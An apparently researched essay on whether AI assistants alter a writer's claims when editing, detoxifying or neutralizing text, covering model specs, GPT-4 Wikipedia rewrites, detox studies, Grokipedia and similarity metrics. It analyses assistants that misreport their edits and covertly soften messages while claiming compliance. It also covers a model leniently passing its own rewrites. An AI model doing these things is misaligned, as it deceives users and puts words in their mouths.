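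OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Much of their guidance on honesty and neutrality is about what an assistant says in its own voice, so it applies only indirectly when the assistant edits a letter for someone else.

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models not to tell even white lies, and not to mislead people through selective framing or technically true statements. Claude may be tactful about what it emphasizes, as long as it stays honest. On political subjects, it should by default prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. But the honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, which Claude itself puts forward as true. Claude can write a one-sided essay at a user's request without lying, because neither takes the essay as a statement of what Claude believes.

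By the same reasoning, if Claude added "Thank you for looking into the leak" to the tenant's letter, Claude wouldn't be lying, since the tenant is the one thanking the landlord. The norms would still cover what Claude tells the tenant about the edit, and "I've corrected the grammar" would leave a false impression. Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and inventing a repair when asked for better English is surely too liberal.

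OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the company's Model Spec on 29 October 2026. This version is organized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. This again is a rule about the model's own answers. The value of honesty extends a little further, because it includes being truthful about what the model does, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An assistant that changed the tenant's claim and reported only a grammar check would fall short of that.

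The passage closest to the fourth view is OpenAI's discussion of an angry email, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI lets the model point out that the user might later regret sending the email, and help the user reflect. But the model must not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they would eventually make. OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. Under the same rule, an editing assistant could ask whether the tenant wants to sound less angry, but could not add an expression of gratitude without asking.

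Most people would probably agree about that case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they help little with difficult decisions. A user's request to make an email "more professional" would have been a harder test.

An earlier version dealt more explicitly with the assistant's voice and the user's. OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to avoid subjective terms on controversial topics unless it was quoting or citing someone. But it also told the assistant to argue for any viewpoint when asked, such as limiting city buildings to three storeys. Another example mixes the two voices. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer notes that his regime was responsible for the deaths of millions, then makes the argument. The reminder is fair, and in the chat it is plainly the assistant's own comment. If the user pasted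 the whole answer into a debate speech, the reminder would become the user's concession to the other side.

The rule most like the copyeditor's norm, "Avoid overstepping," dates from February 2025. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists it among the rules that users could override. A model asked to transform a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, was to change only what it had been asked to change. This would protect the tenant who asked only for correct English. It is less help to someone who asks for a "clearer" or "stronger" letter, because the rule doesn't define how much such a request covers. None of these rules specifically requires an assistant to point out that an edited text now makes a different claim.

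The documents also describe the companies' aims, which may differ from what their products do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target and gives reasons OpenAI's models don't yet fully match it, including that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. OpenAI repeated in October that its models fell short. Finding out whether assistants actually stick to editing requires experiments.

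### Whether accepting an edit makes it the writer's own

The tenant could have read the letter before sending it, so the tenant is arguably responsible for every word. Goffman's scheme partly supports this, because the principal needn't have chosen the words. Someone who signs a ghostwritten article, for example, is committed to its claims. The landlord is also entitled to take the letter at face value, since otherwise anyone could disown an awkward sentence by blaming the software.

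This settles what the tenant owes the landlord, but not how the assistant should have treated the tenant. Suppose a secretary changes the price in a letter and the manager signs it without noticing. The customer may be able to hold the company to the new price. The manager will still have good reason to be furious with the secretary, largely because the signed letter is a commitment to the customer.

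Whether accepting an edit counts as consent to it depends largely on what the writer knew. Someone who asks for a grammar check will look mainly at the grammar, so the tenant could miss a changed claim in a letter that reads well. If the assistant had written, "I've also thanked the landlord and implied that a repair was under way", and the tenant had sent the letter anyway, the objection would succeed, because the tenant would have chosen the new claim, however unwisely. The participants in the gun policy chats were closer to this position because they saw each suggestion before choosing it.

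A request can also make some loss of content unavoidable. Someone who asks for a 30-page report to be cut to 300 words has agreed to lose most of its claims, but not to change the meaning of those that remain. "Sales fell in the north" shouldn't become "sales fell" if sales rose everywhere else.

When an assistant sends messages as well as drafting them, the writer may have no chance to accept its changes. OpenAI has a principle for such cases, "Control and communicate side effects", and lists reducing bad surprises among the things a model should weigh when it acts for someone. A changed claim could reasonably count as a side effect of tidying an email. But Mowshowitz points out that the October 2026 update moved the principle down to the level that users can override. A user who switched it off for convenience might not realize that this could affect what their emails commit them to.

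### Whether asking for a professional tone is asking for a weaker claim

A writer who asks for a professional version is asking for changes to more than the grammar. Professional letters contain fewer accusations than angry ones, and academic papers contain more hedges than blog posts. So it would be strange for the tenant to ask for a professional letter and then complain that the assistant had removed "ignored".

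Part of this is right. The request gives the assistant permission to change the tone, and perhaps to drop a word that expresses a judgement. But the assistant can often make a text professional at a much lower cost to the claim than the thank-you letter would suggest:

> I reported the leak on 3 March. You took no action, and the ceiling collapsed on 20 April.

Replacing "ignored" with "took no action" loses very little. "Ignored" suggests that the landlord knew about the leak and chose to do nothing, while "took no action" leaves the reason open. The new version keeps the dates and the failure to act, and many solicitors would prefer it because it is harder to dispute. An assistant that wrote it would have taken the request seriously without assuming it had permission to concede anything.

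OpenAI makes a similar distinction for its models' own answers. A model may adjust its default tone and style to fit the context, but OpenAI says that truthfulness and objectivity should change only when the user explicitly asks, and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The same rule would be sensible for editing, though it wasn't written for that. An assistant asked for a professional tone could then change the tone, but it would need a more explicit request before changing the account of what happened to the ceiling.

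The distinction is hardest to apply where weaker claims are part of the style. A student who asks an assistant to make "this proves that sleep improves memory" sound academic will probably get "this suggests that sleep may improve memory", and may have wanted that. A supervisor would make the same change, but would also explain that one small experiment can't prove the claim. If the assistant weakens the claim without comment, the student gets a better sentence but doesn't learn what was wrong with the original. If the experiment was large and its result was clear, the new sentence understates the finding.

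When a request has two possible readings, the assistant can cover both. According to Mowshowitz, under the current Spec, the model should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request where it can, and check with users who might not endorse the request on reflection. For the student, the assistant could write "demonstrates" and add a note offering "suggests" if the evidence is limited.

### Declining to help with abuse

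Even if only the writer may change the claim, an assistant can still refuse to polish a text. Suppose a user writes "Everyone on the night shift is a thief" in a message to colleagues and asks the assistant to make it more cutting. A human editor could refuse this job, and so could an assistant, because the user's right to decide what the message says doesn't oblige anyone to help write it.

It matters whether the user knows about the refusal. After an open refusal, the user still has the original message and can send it, rewrite it or drop it. If the assistant instead returns "Some colleagues on the night shift could be more careful with stock" and presents it as the sharper version, the user may send a message they don't believe, and the night shift will reply to an opinion that nobody holds. The assistant will have deceived the person who asked for its help, even though the workplace may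 well be calmer as a result.

The developers' documents are clearer here than about ordinary editing. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not give its reasons for declining but must not hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. In one example OpenAI published in 2025, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks for a distance in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment counts as a violation because it misleads the user. A company that sets up a writing assistant to tone down complaints could likewise have it tell employees that it can't make a message harsher, and then offer a milder version.

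An assistant can also decline only part of a job. It could proofread a long complaint, leave one threatening sentence untouched, and say so. It could offer "I think someone on the night shift is stealing" as a different claim that the user might prefer. Only the user knows whether they meant that or have any grounds for it.

A platform has a similar choice when someone tries to post an abusive message. It can refuse to publish the message and offer the writer a milder version to approve, which would keep much of what defenders of softening want to save. This doesn't work so well in a fast multiplayer game, where a warning about a monster would come too late if the player had to approve a new version first. There the program could remove swearing automatically, and go back to hash marks for any message whose claim it would have to change.

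## How often rewriters asked to remove bias or abuse change the claim

How often rewriting changes a claim helps determine whether a platform needs a writer's approval for every rewrite. Few researchers have counted changed claims. Most have instead counted changed words, asked people whether the meaning stayed the same, or used a program to score how similar the rewrite is to the original.

### GPT-4 as a Wikipedia editor

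Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, took 200 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus that Wikipedia editors had already neutralized. They had an early 2024 version of GPT-4 neutralize the original versions, then compared its edits with the editors'.

They tried two prompts, both including Wikipedia's neutrality rules. One had GPT-4 rewrite the sentence straight away, while the other had it criticize the sentence for breaking the rules, then use the criticism to revise it. They ran each prompt with and without an extra instruction to change only what was necessary, which produced 800 rewrites.

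On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of its deletions matched theirs. Suppose an editor neutralizes the blogger's sentence about the ministry by deleting "damn" and "reckless", and a model deletes those words plus "killed", "last" and "winter". The model has made both of the editor's deletions, but only two of its five deletions, or 40%, match the editor's.

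GPT-4 also changed more words than the editors did. Leaving out common words such as "the", it added 8.0 words per sentence and removed 5.8, while the editors added 1.4 and removed 2.4. The balance between adding and removing matters for the claim because an addition can commit the writer to something new, while a deletion usually leaves the writer committed to less.

The extra instruction reduced the unnecessary changes but didn't eliminate them:

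| Prompt | Told to edit minimally? | Share of editors' removals that GPT-4 also made | Share of GPT-4's removals that editors also made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite directly | No | 77% | 37% |
| Rewrite directly | Yes | 67% | 47% |
| Criticize, then rewrite | No | 89% | 29% |
| Criticize, then rewrite | Yes | 82% | 36% |

Even in the most restrained condition, about half of the words GPT-4 removed were ones the editors had kept, and it missed a third of the words they had removed. Telling the model to edit less made it less likely to either damage or fix the sentence. Asking it to criticize the sentence first made both more likely, perhaps because it then had a list of faults to correct.

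A removal can differ from the editor's without being a mistake, because each sentence in the corpus reflects one editor's decision, and another editor might have cut different words. Many of GPT-4's extra changes corrected grammar or style. We have to read the sentences to find out whether the claims changed.

### What GPT-4's extra changes did to the claims

Ashkinaze and colleagues print several rewrites in full. These four all include a change to what the sentence asserts:

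| Subject | Original | Wikipedia's editor | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A herbal medicine clinic | "can treat" many conditions | "treats" them | "claims to treat" them, or "provides services for" them |
| A language in Java | "Unfortunately", people rarely use it, "especially because they think" it out of date | Removed "Unfortunately" | "possibly because it is perceived as" out of date |
| A wrestler | Fans cheered "due to the awesome freestyle raps" | Removed "awesome" | Fans' views improved "partly due to" the raps |
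| A photographer | "the noted photographer" | Removed "noted" | "widely recognized for his contributions to photography" |

In the clinic sentence, the editor made the claim slightly firmer, since a clinic that "can treat" a condition might not actually do so. GPT-4 weakened it with both prompts. With the prompt that asked for criticism first, it attributed the claim to the clinic, so the new sentence would be true even if the treatments did nothing. With the direct prompt, it wrote that the clinic "provides services for" various conditions, which is true of almost any clinic, whether or not anyone gets better.

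Ashkinaze and colleagues think GPT-4 may have applied the neutrality policy more faithfully than the editor here. They have a point, because reliable sources dispute many claims for herbal medicine and an encyclopedia shouldn't state them as fact. But "claims" also casts doubt on the clinic, while "says it treats" would have attributed the claim without adding doubt. None of these versions keeps the original claim, so the choice between them depends on the sources about the clinic.

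GPT-4's other changes are harder to defend. It changed "especially" to "possibly" in the Java sentence, though nothing there suggests that the author was unsure why people had stopped using the language. It also left out who considers the language out of date. In the wrestling sentence, "partly due to" weakens a causal claim, just as changing "killed" to "contributed to the deaths of" does. Neither change has much to do with neutrality. The photographer's new description is probably more flattering than "noted", the word the editor had removed as biased.

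The researchers picked these examples to illustrate patterns, so we can't use them to estimate how common such changes are. When the researchers annotated a small sample of rewrites themselves, they found that GPT-4 was adding unnecessary words, not new facts. This is less reassuring about hedges than about invented content, because "possibly" adds no fact but still changes what the author has to defend.

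### An insult in somebody else's mouth

A model can also damage a claim by trying to fix a sentence that was already neutral. In another experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues showed GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral-Medium a set of sentences, half biased and half neutralized, and asked which were which. The best combination of model and prompt was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When given no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labelled 83% of the sentences biased. Mistral-Medium labelled too many of them neutral.

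One sentence that the models wrongly labelled as biased reported that an advertisement had "called obama a hypocrite for not supporting armed guards in schools". GPT-4's explanation was that the edit stated an opinion as a fact, but the writer had only reported, apparently correctly, what the advertisement said. The sentence already attributed the opinion, as Wikipedia's policy asks, and the models flagged the insulting word without taking account of who was using it.

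If a model then "corrected" this sentence, it would probably replace "hypocrite" with a milder word such as "inconsistent", and the article would misreport the advertisement. Journalists, historians and court reporters often quote other people's insults, and a program that softens them makes the record less accurate without making the writer more neutral.

### What readers noticed

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked 147 Americans to compare GPT-4's rewrites with the editors', without telling them which were which. All the GPT-4 rewrites came from prompts that included an instruction to edit minimally. Participants judged GPT-4's version more neutral in about 70% of comparisons. They judged it more fluent in 65% of comparisons for the direct prompt and 57% for the prompt with criticism.

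Fluency may have affected the judgements of neutrality, because many of GPT-4's extra edits tidied clumsy prose, and tidy prose can sound impartial. In a smaller follow-up that allowed ties, readers rated the two versions as comparable 21% of the time, though GPT-4 kept its lead.

The readers also judged whether each rewrite had added or removed information, apart from changes that made it more neutral. They thought GPT-4 had removed information in 41% or 42% of cases, depending on the prompt, and that the editors had done so in 40%. They thought GPT-4 had added information in 27% or 34% of cases, again depending on the prompt, and the editors in 28%. Although GPT-4 changed more than three times as many words as the editors, readers thought it removed information about as often.

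This is the best evidence in GPT-4's favour, though the wording of the question weakens it. A reader who thought "claims to treat" was the neutral way to describe the clinic would have left that change out, as the question required. The answers therefore miss cases where making a sentence neutral meant changing its claim. The readers also weren't Wikipedia editors, and they saw each sentence without its article or sources.

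These findings all come from 2024 models. Sun and colleagues' 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4 are the closest follow-up, but they didn't compare the model's rewrites with an editor's word by word, so we can't tell from them whether newer models still change three or four times as many words as people do.

### Added, invented and reversed claims in abusive text

With abusive text, the early programs made much cruder mistakes. Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained a small language model called T5 on comments from news sites. They had no pairs of rude and polite comments to train it on, so the model had to learn the difference from separate collections of each. They sorted its failures into three types:

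- Supererogation means adding related but unnecessary content. The program turned advice to "try reading a bit about it" into advice to do so "before you try to make a comment".
- Hallucination means inventing unrelated content. A complaint that half of teachers don't care became "50% of teachers don't have a phd in anything".
- Position reversal means changing the writer's opinion. "The most idiotic post i have ever read" became "the most important thing i have read on this thread".

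The researchers labelled 100 rewrites by hand and found unnecessary additions in 17% and inventions in 34%, though the inventions often affected only part of a sentence. A rewrite could contain both, so the two figures may overlap. Longer comments led to more inventions.

They didn't count reversals, the most damaging of the three for a writer, but they did suggest a cause. Toxic comments in the training data were mostly negative, so the program learned to associate politeness with approval. When asked to clean up an attack, it tended to write a compliment, where a person would normally write a polite disagreement.

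Weakened claims don't fit any of the three types, so the counts leave them out. One rewrite printed by Laugier and colleagues changes a politician's "russian corruption" to "russian ties", which could be entirely legal. They don't comment on this change, but they do discuss another rewrite, in which "dubya was a moron" became "dubya was a republican", and point out that "republican" isn't a polite synonym for "moron". The new sentence about George W. Bush is true but drops the original opinion.

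Crowdworkers rated the program's rewrites of 100 comments and gave 13% of the rewrites good marks for politeness, fluency and content together. The four older programs in the same test scored 5% or 6%.

People found the task hard too. The researchers asked five crowdworkers to rewrite each of 500 toxic sentences and got 427 usable answers out of 2,500. Some sentences consisted only of insults or threats, which nobody could have rewritten politely. But some workers also wrote bad answers. One turned a sentence calling a politician an incompetent buffoon into "you could find out more about it." We therefore can't infer from the low yield what share of abuse has no inoffensive version.

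### What newer models add

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this sort, but they still add content. In *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite 10,500 abusive Arabic posts in Modern Standard Arabic and three dialects. El-Haj prompted them to preserve each post's meaning, target, stance and purpose. Three native speakers assessed all eight rewrites of each of 300 posts, without knowing that a model had written them.

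In Modern Standard Arabic, the annotators judged that Gemini had preserved the meaning in 92.6% of rewrites and added content in 12.4%. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.3% and 13.1%. In the dialects, GPT-5 added content in about 24% of rewrites and Gemini in 14% to 18%. But the dialect rewrites required the models to adapt the post to the dialect as well as remove the abuse, and either task could have led them to add content, so the figures for Modern Standard Arabic are a better guide to detoxification alone.

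These rates come from a collection that El-Haj had already cleaned. El-Haj rejected refusals, summaries and rewrites that substantially changed or added to the meaning, and had the models produce replacements, which a native speaker then checked. The models' first attempts presumably contained more changed claims than the annotators found, and a moderation tool that posts its first attempt would lack these checks.

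Content added in a rewrite can make a new claim, although El-Haj suggests that it generally supplements the original meaning without altering it, which is true of some additions. In one example, "No, you are the dog, you pig" becomes "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner." El-Haj considers the criticism preserved. But someone who calls a person a pig has said almost nothing about what that person did, while someone who uses the rewrite accuses them of unacceptable behaviour and can be asked to say what it was.

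The Arabic results also show why we shouldn't measure change in meaning by the number of words changed. GPT-5's rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic changed the fewest words of the eight sets and were the shortest on average, but they scored lowest for preserving meaning. A short rewrite can leave out a claim that a longer one keeps in completely different words.

### Over-editing in Tatar and English

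*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* tested several commercial models on Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. The prompt asked for as little editing as possible and told the models not to change anything that wasn't toxic. These are the results for 600 sentences from the 2025 detoxification competition, with both scores running from 0 to 1:

| Rewriter | Non-toxicity | Similarity to original |
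|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Deleting words on a list | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The researchers conclude that the models changed the text too much. The native speakers removed more abuse and also scored higher on similarity to the originals, so the models' extra changes didn't make them better at removing abuse. Similarity scores have weaknesses, which the next section examines. The native speakers also made substantial edits. In a further 701 sentences that the team collected, the annotators reworded 607 and only deleted words from 60, and their versions still stayed closer to the originals than any model's did.

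The prompt may have contributed to the problem. Its first sample rewrite turns a sentence meaning roughly "What a stupid person you are!" into "You're mistaken!", which replaces an insult to someone's intelligence with a claim that they got something wrong. A model that imitated this example would be following instructions when it changed the writer's claim.

The researchers attribute the difference to the models' weakness in Tatar, especially its slang. That is plausible, but a similar difference appears in English. In *LLM in the Loop*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the toxic sentences from ParaDetox, Logacheva and colleagues' collection of human rewrites. They then trained one copy of BART on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites and another on the human ones. The copy trained on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites scored 0.70 for similarity to the original text, against 0.85 for the other,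 but it was much more fluent (0.91 against 0.71).

Yuan and colleagues describe the two collections as comparable in overall quality. That seems fair if the aim is readable, inoffensive text, but for someone who wants their claim preserved, the difference in similarity matters more than the gain in fluency.

### Refusals and what they hide

Yuan and colleagues then built ParaDeHate, a collection of hate speech with inoffensive rewrites. They gave GPT-4o-mini 11,905 posts, and it refused to rewrite 4,103 of them. Given a more detailed prompt, it rewrote 474 of those. This brought the total to 8,276 rewritten posts, leaving 30% without a rewrite.

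Although a refusal doesn't change a claim, refusals affect the measured rate of changed claims because the posts a model refuses are likely to be among the hardest to rewrite faithfully. A study that measures only the remaining rewrites therefore covers the easier posts.

GPT-4o-mini also checked its own rewrites, and the pipeline was supposed to discard any that changed the meaning or were still toxic. The final collection has 8,276 pairs, exactly the number of posts the model agreed to rewrite, so the checks don't seem to have removed any. It seems more likely that the model was too lenient in checking its own rewrites than that every rewrite was good, especially as the ParaDeHate rewrites scored only 0.74 for similarity.

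### Grokipedia and the rewriting of whole articles

Rewriting a whole article gives a model more freedom than rewriting a sentence, because the model can also choose which facts to include and which sources to trust. The largest example is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 and that its Grok model writes. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) reports that xAI's stated aim was to "purge out the propaganda" and provide truthful entries. Musk promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

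Grokipedia isn't a clean test of neutralization, since outsiders don't know what instructions Grok received or exactly how it used Wikipedia's text. But much of it clearly began as Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected almost all of the 885,279 articles available at launch and found that 56% carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia. Some passages were identical in both encyclopedias, including errors such as the statement that an Indian power station was "Commissioned on 1996".

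Grok seems to have left most of the routine articles alone and rewritten the contentious ones. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 in similarity to Wikipedia, where 1 means identical, and those without it averaged 0.77. Articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial averaged 0.73, and 93% of them had no notice. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) compared articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found that Grokipedia mostly kept the same people and relations between them. It differed mainly in evaluative language, with more emphasis on conflict and more moralizing.

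Triedman and Mantzarlis give examples of changed claims. Wikipedia's account of media bias in the United States begins with the partisan newspapers of the 18th century. Grokipedia defines the subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant in the news coverage of major mainstream outlets". This assumes that the slant exists and runs in one direction, both of which people dispute. Wikipedia's article on masculism, a movement concerned with men's rights, cites scholars who consider it anti-feminist, while Grokipedia's states that the movement's "core claims draw on verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone". Grokipedia's article on the British prime minister Keir Starmer gives more prominence than Wikipedia's to criticism of how prosecutors under Starmer handled child sexual exploitation cases, a criticism Musk has also made.

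The first two changes seem less neutral by the standards of Wikipedia's own policy, because Grokipedia states a contested view as fact. The Starmer case is less clear, because Grokipedia's article might give criticism too much weight, or Wikipedia's might have given it too little. Triedman and Mantzarlis say they have too few examples to do more than suggest an ideological slant.

### Which sources changed

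Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the sources cited by Wikipedia and Grokipedia, using a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate publications they often argue about. Sources rated "generally reliable" made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's, while those rated "generally unreliable" made up 2.9% of Wikipedia's and 5.4% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia cited at least one blacklisted source in 0.6% of its articles. Grokipedia did so in 5.5% of its articles, and in 21.7% of those on controversial topics.

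Ratings from outside Wikipedia gave a similar result. Sources with good ratings supplied 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, and Wikipedia never did. The outside ratings matter because Wikipedia's editors drew up the list, and Musk's complaint is that they trust the wrong publications. Triedman also works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation, though he did this research independently.

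Some citations are to Grok's own output. For one statement, the article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites a public conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described its findings as "some solid, some speculative". The encyclopedia presented one of these findings without that caveat.

Yasseri and Mohammadi compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 17,790 of the most heavily edited topics. Grokipedia's articles were longer, at about 7,700 words compared with 6,300, but had fewer references per thousand words, at 21 compared with 35. In the Grokipedia articles that differed most from Wikipedia's, the news sources were further to the right on average, mainly in politics, history and religion. This measures the publications' reputations, not the articles' claims. An article can cite a conservative newspaper for an election result without changing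 what it asserts.

*LLMpedia* (2026) presents an encyclopedia generated from a language model's own knowledge and compares its accuracy with Grokipedia's by extracting and checking individual factual claims. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but it had a smaller share of true claims than LLMpedia and more than twice the share of false ones. Checkers using Wikipedia as evidence could neither confirm nor refute 19.1% of Grokipedia's claims. However, the extraction instructions excluded opinions, vague statements and anything hedged, so if Grok had changed "caused" to "may have caused", the claim would not have been counted.

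### Which encyclopedia reads as more biased

Whether Grokipedia is more or less biased than Wikipedia is a matter of judgement, and researchers have mostly used other programs to judge it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four language models to rate articles on 1,394 government members from around the world. The models rated Grokipedia's articles as biased 39% of the time and Wikipedia's 29.7%. The bias was usually in the politician's favour. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia those with socially liberal views.

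The models disagreed widely about how much bias there was. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, and DeepSeek 87%. But all four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, though Grok found the smallest difference. The definition of neutrality in the prompt came from Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same.

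In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) used a classifier that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. They applied it to biographies of American politicians in February and November 2026. In February, Grokipedia's version seemed more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. On both sites, the author seemed more conservative when the politician's voting record was more conservative, but this effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. Biographies of the most liberal politicians moved left.

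One of their examples shows why such scores are hard to interpret. Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a bill restricting abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia's version begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". With that phrase, the classifier's estimated probability that the author supports conservatives rose from almost zero to almost one. The phrase adds a claim about DeWine's past, which may well be true and relevant. It also uses one side's preferred name for its position, although "opponent of abortion" would have given readers the same information. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one.

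Results also depend on when researchers collected the articles. Vlahos and colleagues found that the average article in their sample shrank from about 15,500 words in Grokipedia's first version to 6,500 in its second. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, followed by no changes between late April and early August. The partisan pattern survived the rewrite, since Koch and Posztos got almost the same averages in November as in February. But the examples from October 2025 may no longer be on the site.

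The site's records are of limited help in tracing what happened to a particular claim. In several cases DiResta and Robertson reviewed, the log listed users' corrections as rejected even though the article seemed to include them.

### What a direct count would need

The Arabic figure is the closest to a rate of changed claims, because people read each rewrite and judged whether it meant the same as the original. In Modern Standard Arabic, they found that roughly 7% to 14% of rewrites changed the meaning, even though the models were told to preserve it and El-Haj had already replaced the worst results. At that rate, if a platform rewrote 100,000 posts a day, roughly 7,000 to 14,000 of them would make their writers appear to have said something they didn't mean.

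A general rate isn't enough. The annotators answered only yes or no, so they may have passed a rewrite that changed "killed" to "contributed to the deaths of" because it was still about the same deaths. Some studies overstate the damage by counting changed words, many of which are synonyms or corrections, while others understate it by leaving out refusals and failed attempts.

We also can't measure progress by comparing the 34% of rewrites with invented content in 2021 with the 12% to 25% that had new content in 2026. The two studies used different languages, kinds of abuse and definitions, and only the later one replaced bad rewrites before counting. Current models are obviously better than T5, but we can't tell from these numbers by how much.

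To count these changes directly, readers would apply the truth test to each pair of sentences and record whether the rewrite weakened, strengthened, attributed, dropped or reversed the claim. They would record the type of change because a writer might accept some types and object to others. A few careful readers could probably do this for GPT-4's 800 Wikipedia rewrites in a week or two. They would also need to check the editors' 200 versions in the same way, because an editor who changes "can treat" to "treats" has changed the claim too.

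## Whether automatic measures detect a changed claim

Comparing every rewrite with its original by hand is slow, so researchers usually use software. A content-preservation measure scores how much of the original's meaning the rewrite keeps. Developers use these scores to rank their programs and discard bad training pairs, and one such measure supplied part of the reward for training the model that rewrites inappropriate arguments. If a measure gives a perfect score when "contributed to the deaths of" replaces "killed", a developer who relies on it won't find out that a program makes this change.

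### Counting shared words

The measure BLEU comes from machine translation, where it compares a program's translation with a human one. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, report that word-overlap measures, and BLEU in particular, are still the most common way to check whether a rewrite has kept the content. As human rewrites are expensive, researchers often compare the program's version with the original sentence instead:

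> BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the rewrite's words that also occur in the original, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for runs of two, three and four words. The factor b lowers the score if the rewrite is shorter than the original.

Take the sentence about the ministry's damn reckless cuts, which killed 40 patients last winter, and compare two ways of rewriting it:

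| Rewrite | Words shared | Pairs | Threes | Fours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The ministry's damn reckless cuts did not kill 40 patients last winter." | 9 of 12 | 7 of 11 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| "Last winter, the ministry's reckless cuts caused the deaths of 40 patients." | 8 of 12 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 |

The first rewrite denies the accusation and scores 0.53. The second makes the same accusation without the swearing and scores zero, because it has no run of three words in common with the original. Most software adjusts the formula to avoid a zero, but the denial would still score much higher. Putting "Critics say" in front of the original sentence leaves every run of words intact and scores 0.81, although the blogger no longer makes the accusation.

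METEOR, a related measure, also counts words with the same stem as matches. It would match "kill" with "killed", which would make the denial look even more faithful.

### Comparing meanings as numbers

Newer measures try to recognize that "killed" and "caused the deaths of" are close in meaning. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of several hundred numbers, and sentences that people use in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists, a and b, then serves as a similarity score:

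> cosine = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line cancels out the lists' lengths. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1.

Sentences about the same subject will usually get a high similarity score whatever they say about it. "The ministry's cuts affected patients last winter" is about the same ministry, cuts, patients and winter as the original, so we should expect a high cosine similarity even though it leaves out the deaths. We should expect the same for the version that says the cuts did not cause any deaths. The scores also have no fixed meaning, because they depend on the embedding model. For the 2025 detoxification competition, Dementieva and colleagues compared the rewrites that two Hebrew speakers had written for the same sentences. One embedding model gave these rewrites an average similarity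 of 0.89 and another gave them 0.94.

BERTScore represents each word as a list of numbers from a model like BERT, finds the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. It does this in both directions, so both missing and added words affect the score. But averaging can hide a single word that changes the claim. Suppose nine words in a ten-word rewrite have matches at 0.98, and the best match for the tenth, "not", is only 0.50. The average for the rewrite is still 0.93, so it looks like a good paraphrase.

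BERTScore can stay high even when a rewritten text loses the original's facts. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, Zou, Tong and Li (2026) deleted parts of BBC news articles and had Google's Gemini reconstruct the text from what was left. Their crudest method removed characters at regular intervals, regardless of word boundaries. When half the characters were removed, Gemini's reconstructions contained essentially none of the original facts, but their BERTScore stayed above 0.80 because Gemini wrote fluent news prose, which resembles other news prose.

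Four annotators confirmed the problem with two gentler methods of deletion by checking 54 reconstructions. When only a tenth of the text had survived deletion, they found 3% of the facts intact, yet those reconstructions still scored about 0.84. ROUGE-L, an older kind of measure based on word overlap, fell to 0.14 on the same texts, so it reflected the loss of facts better in this case.

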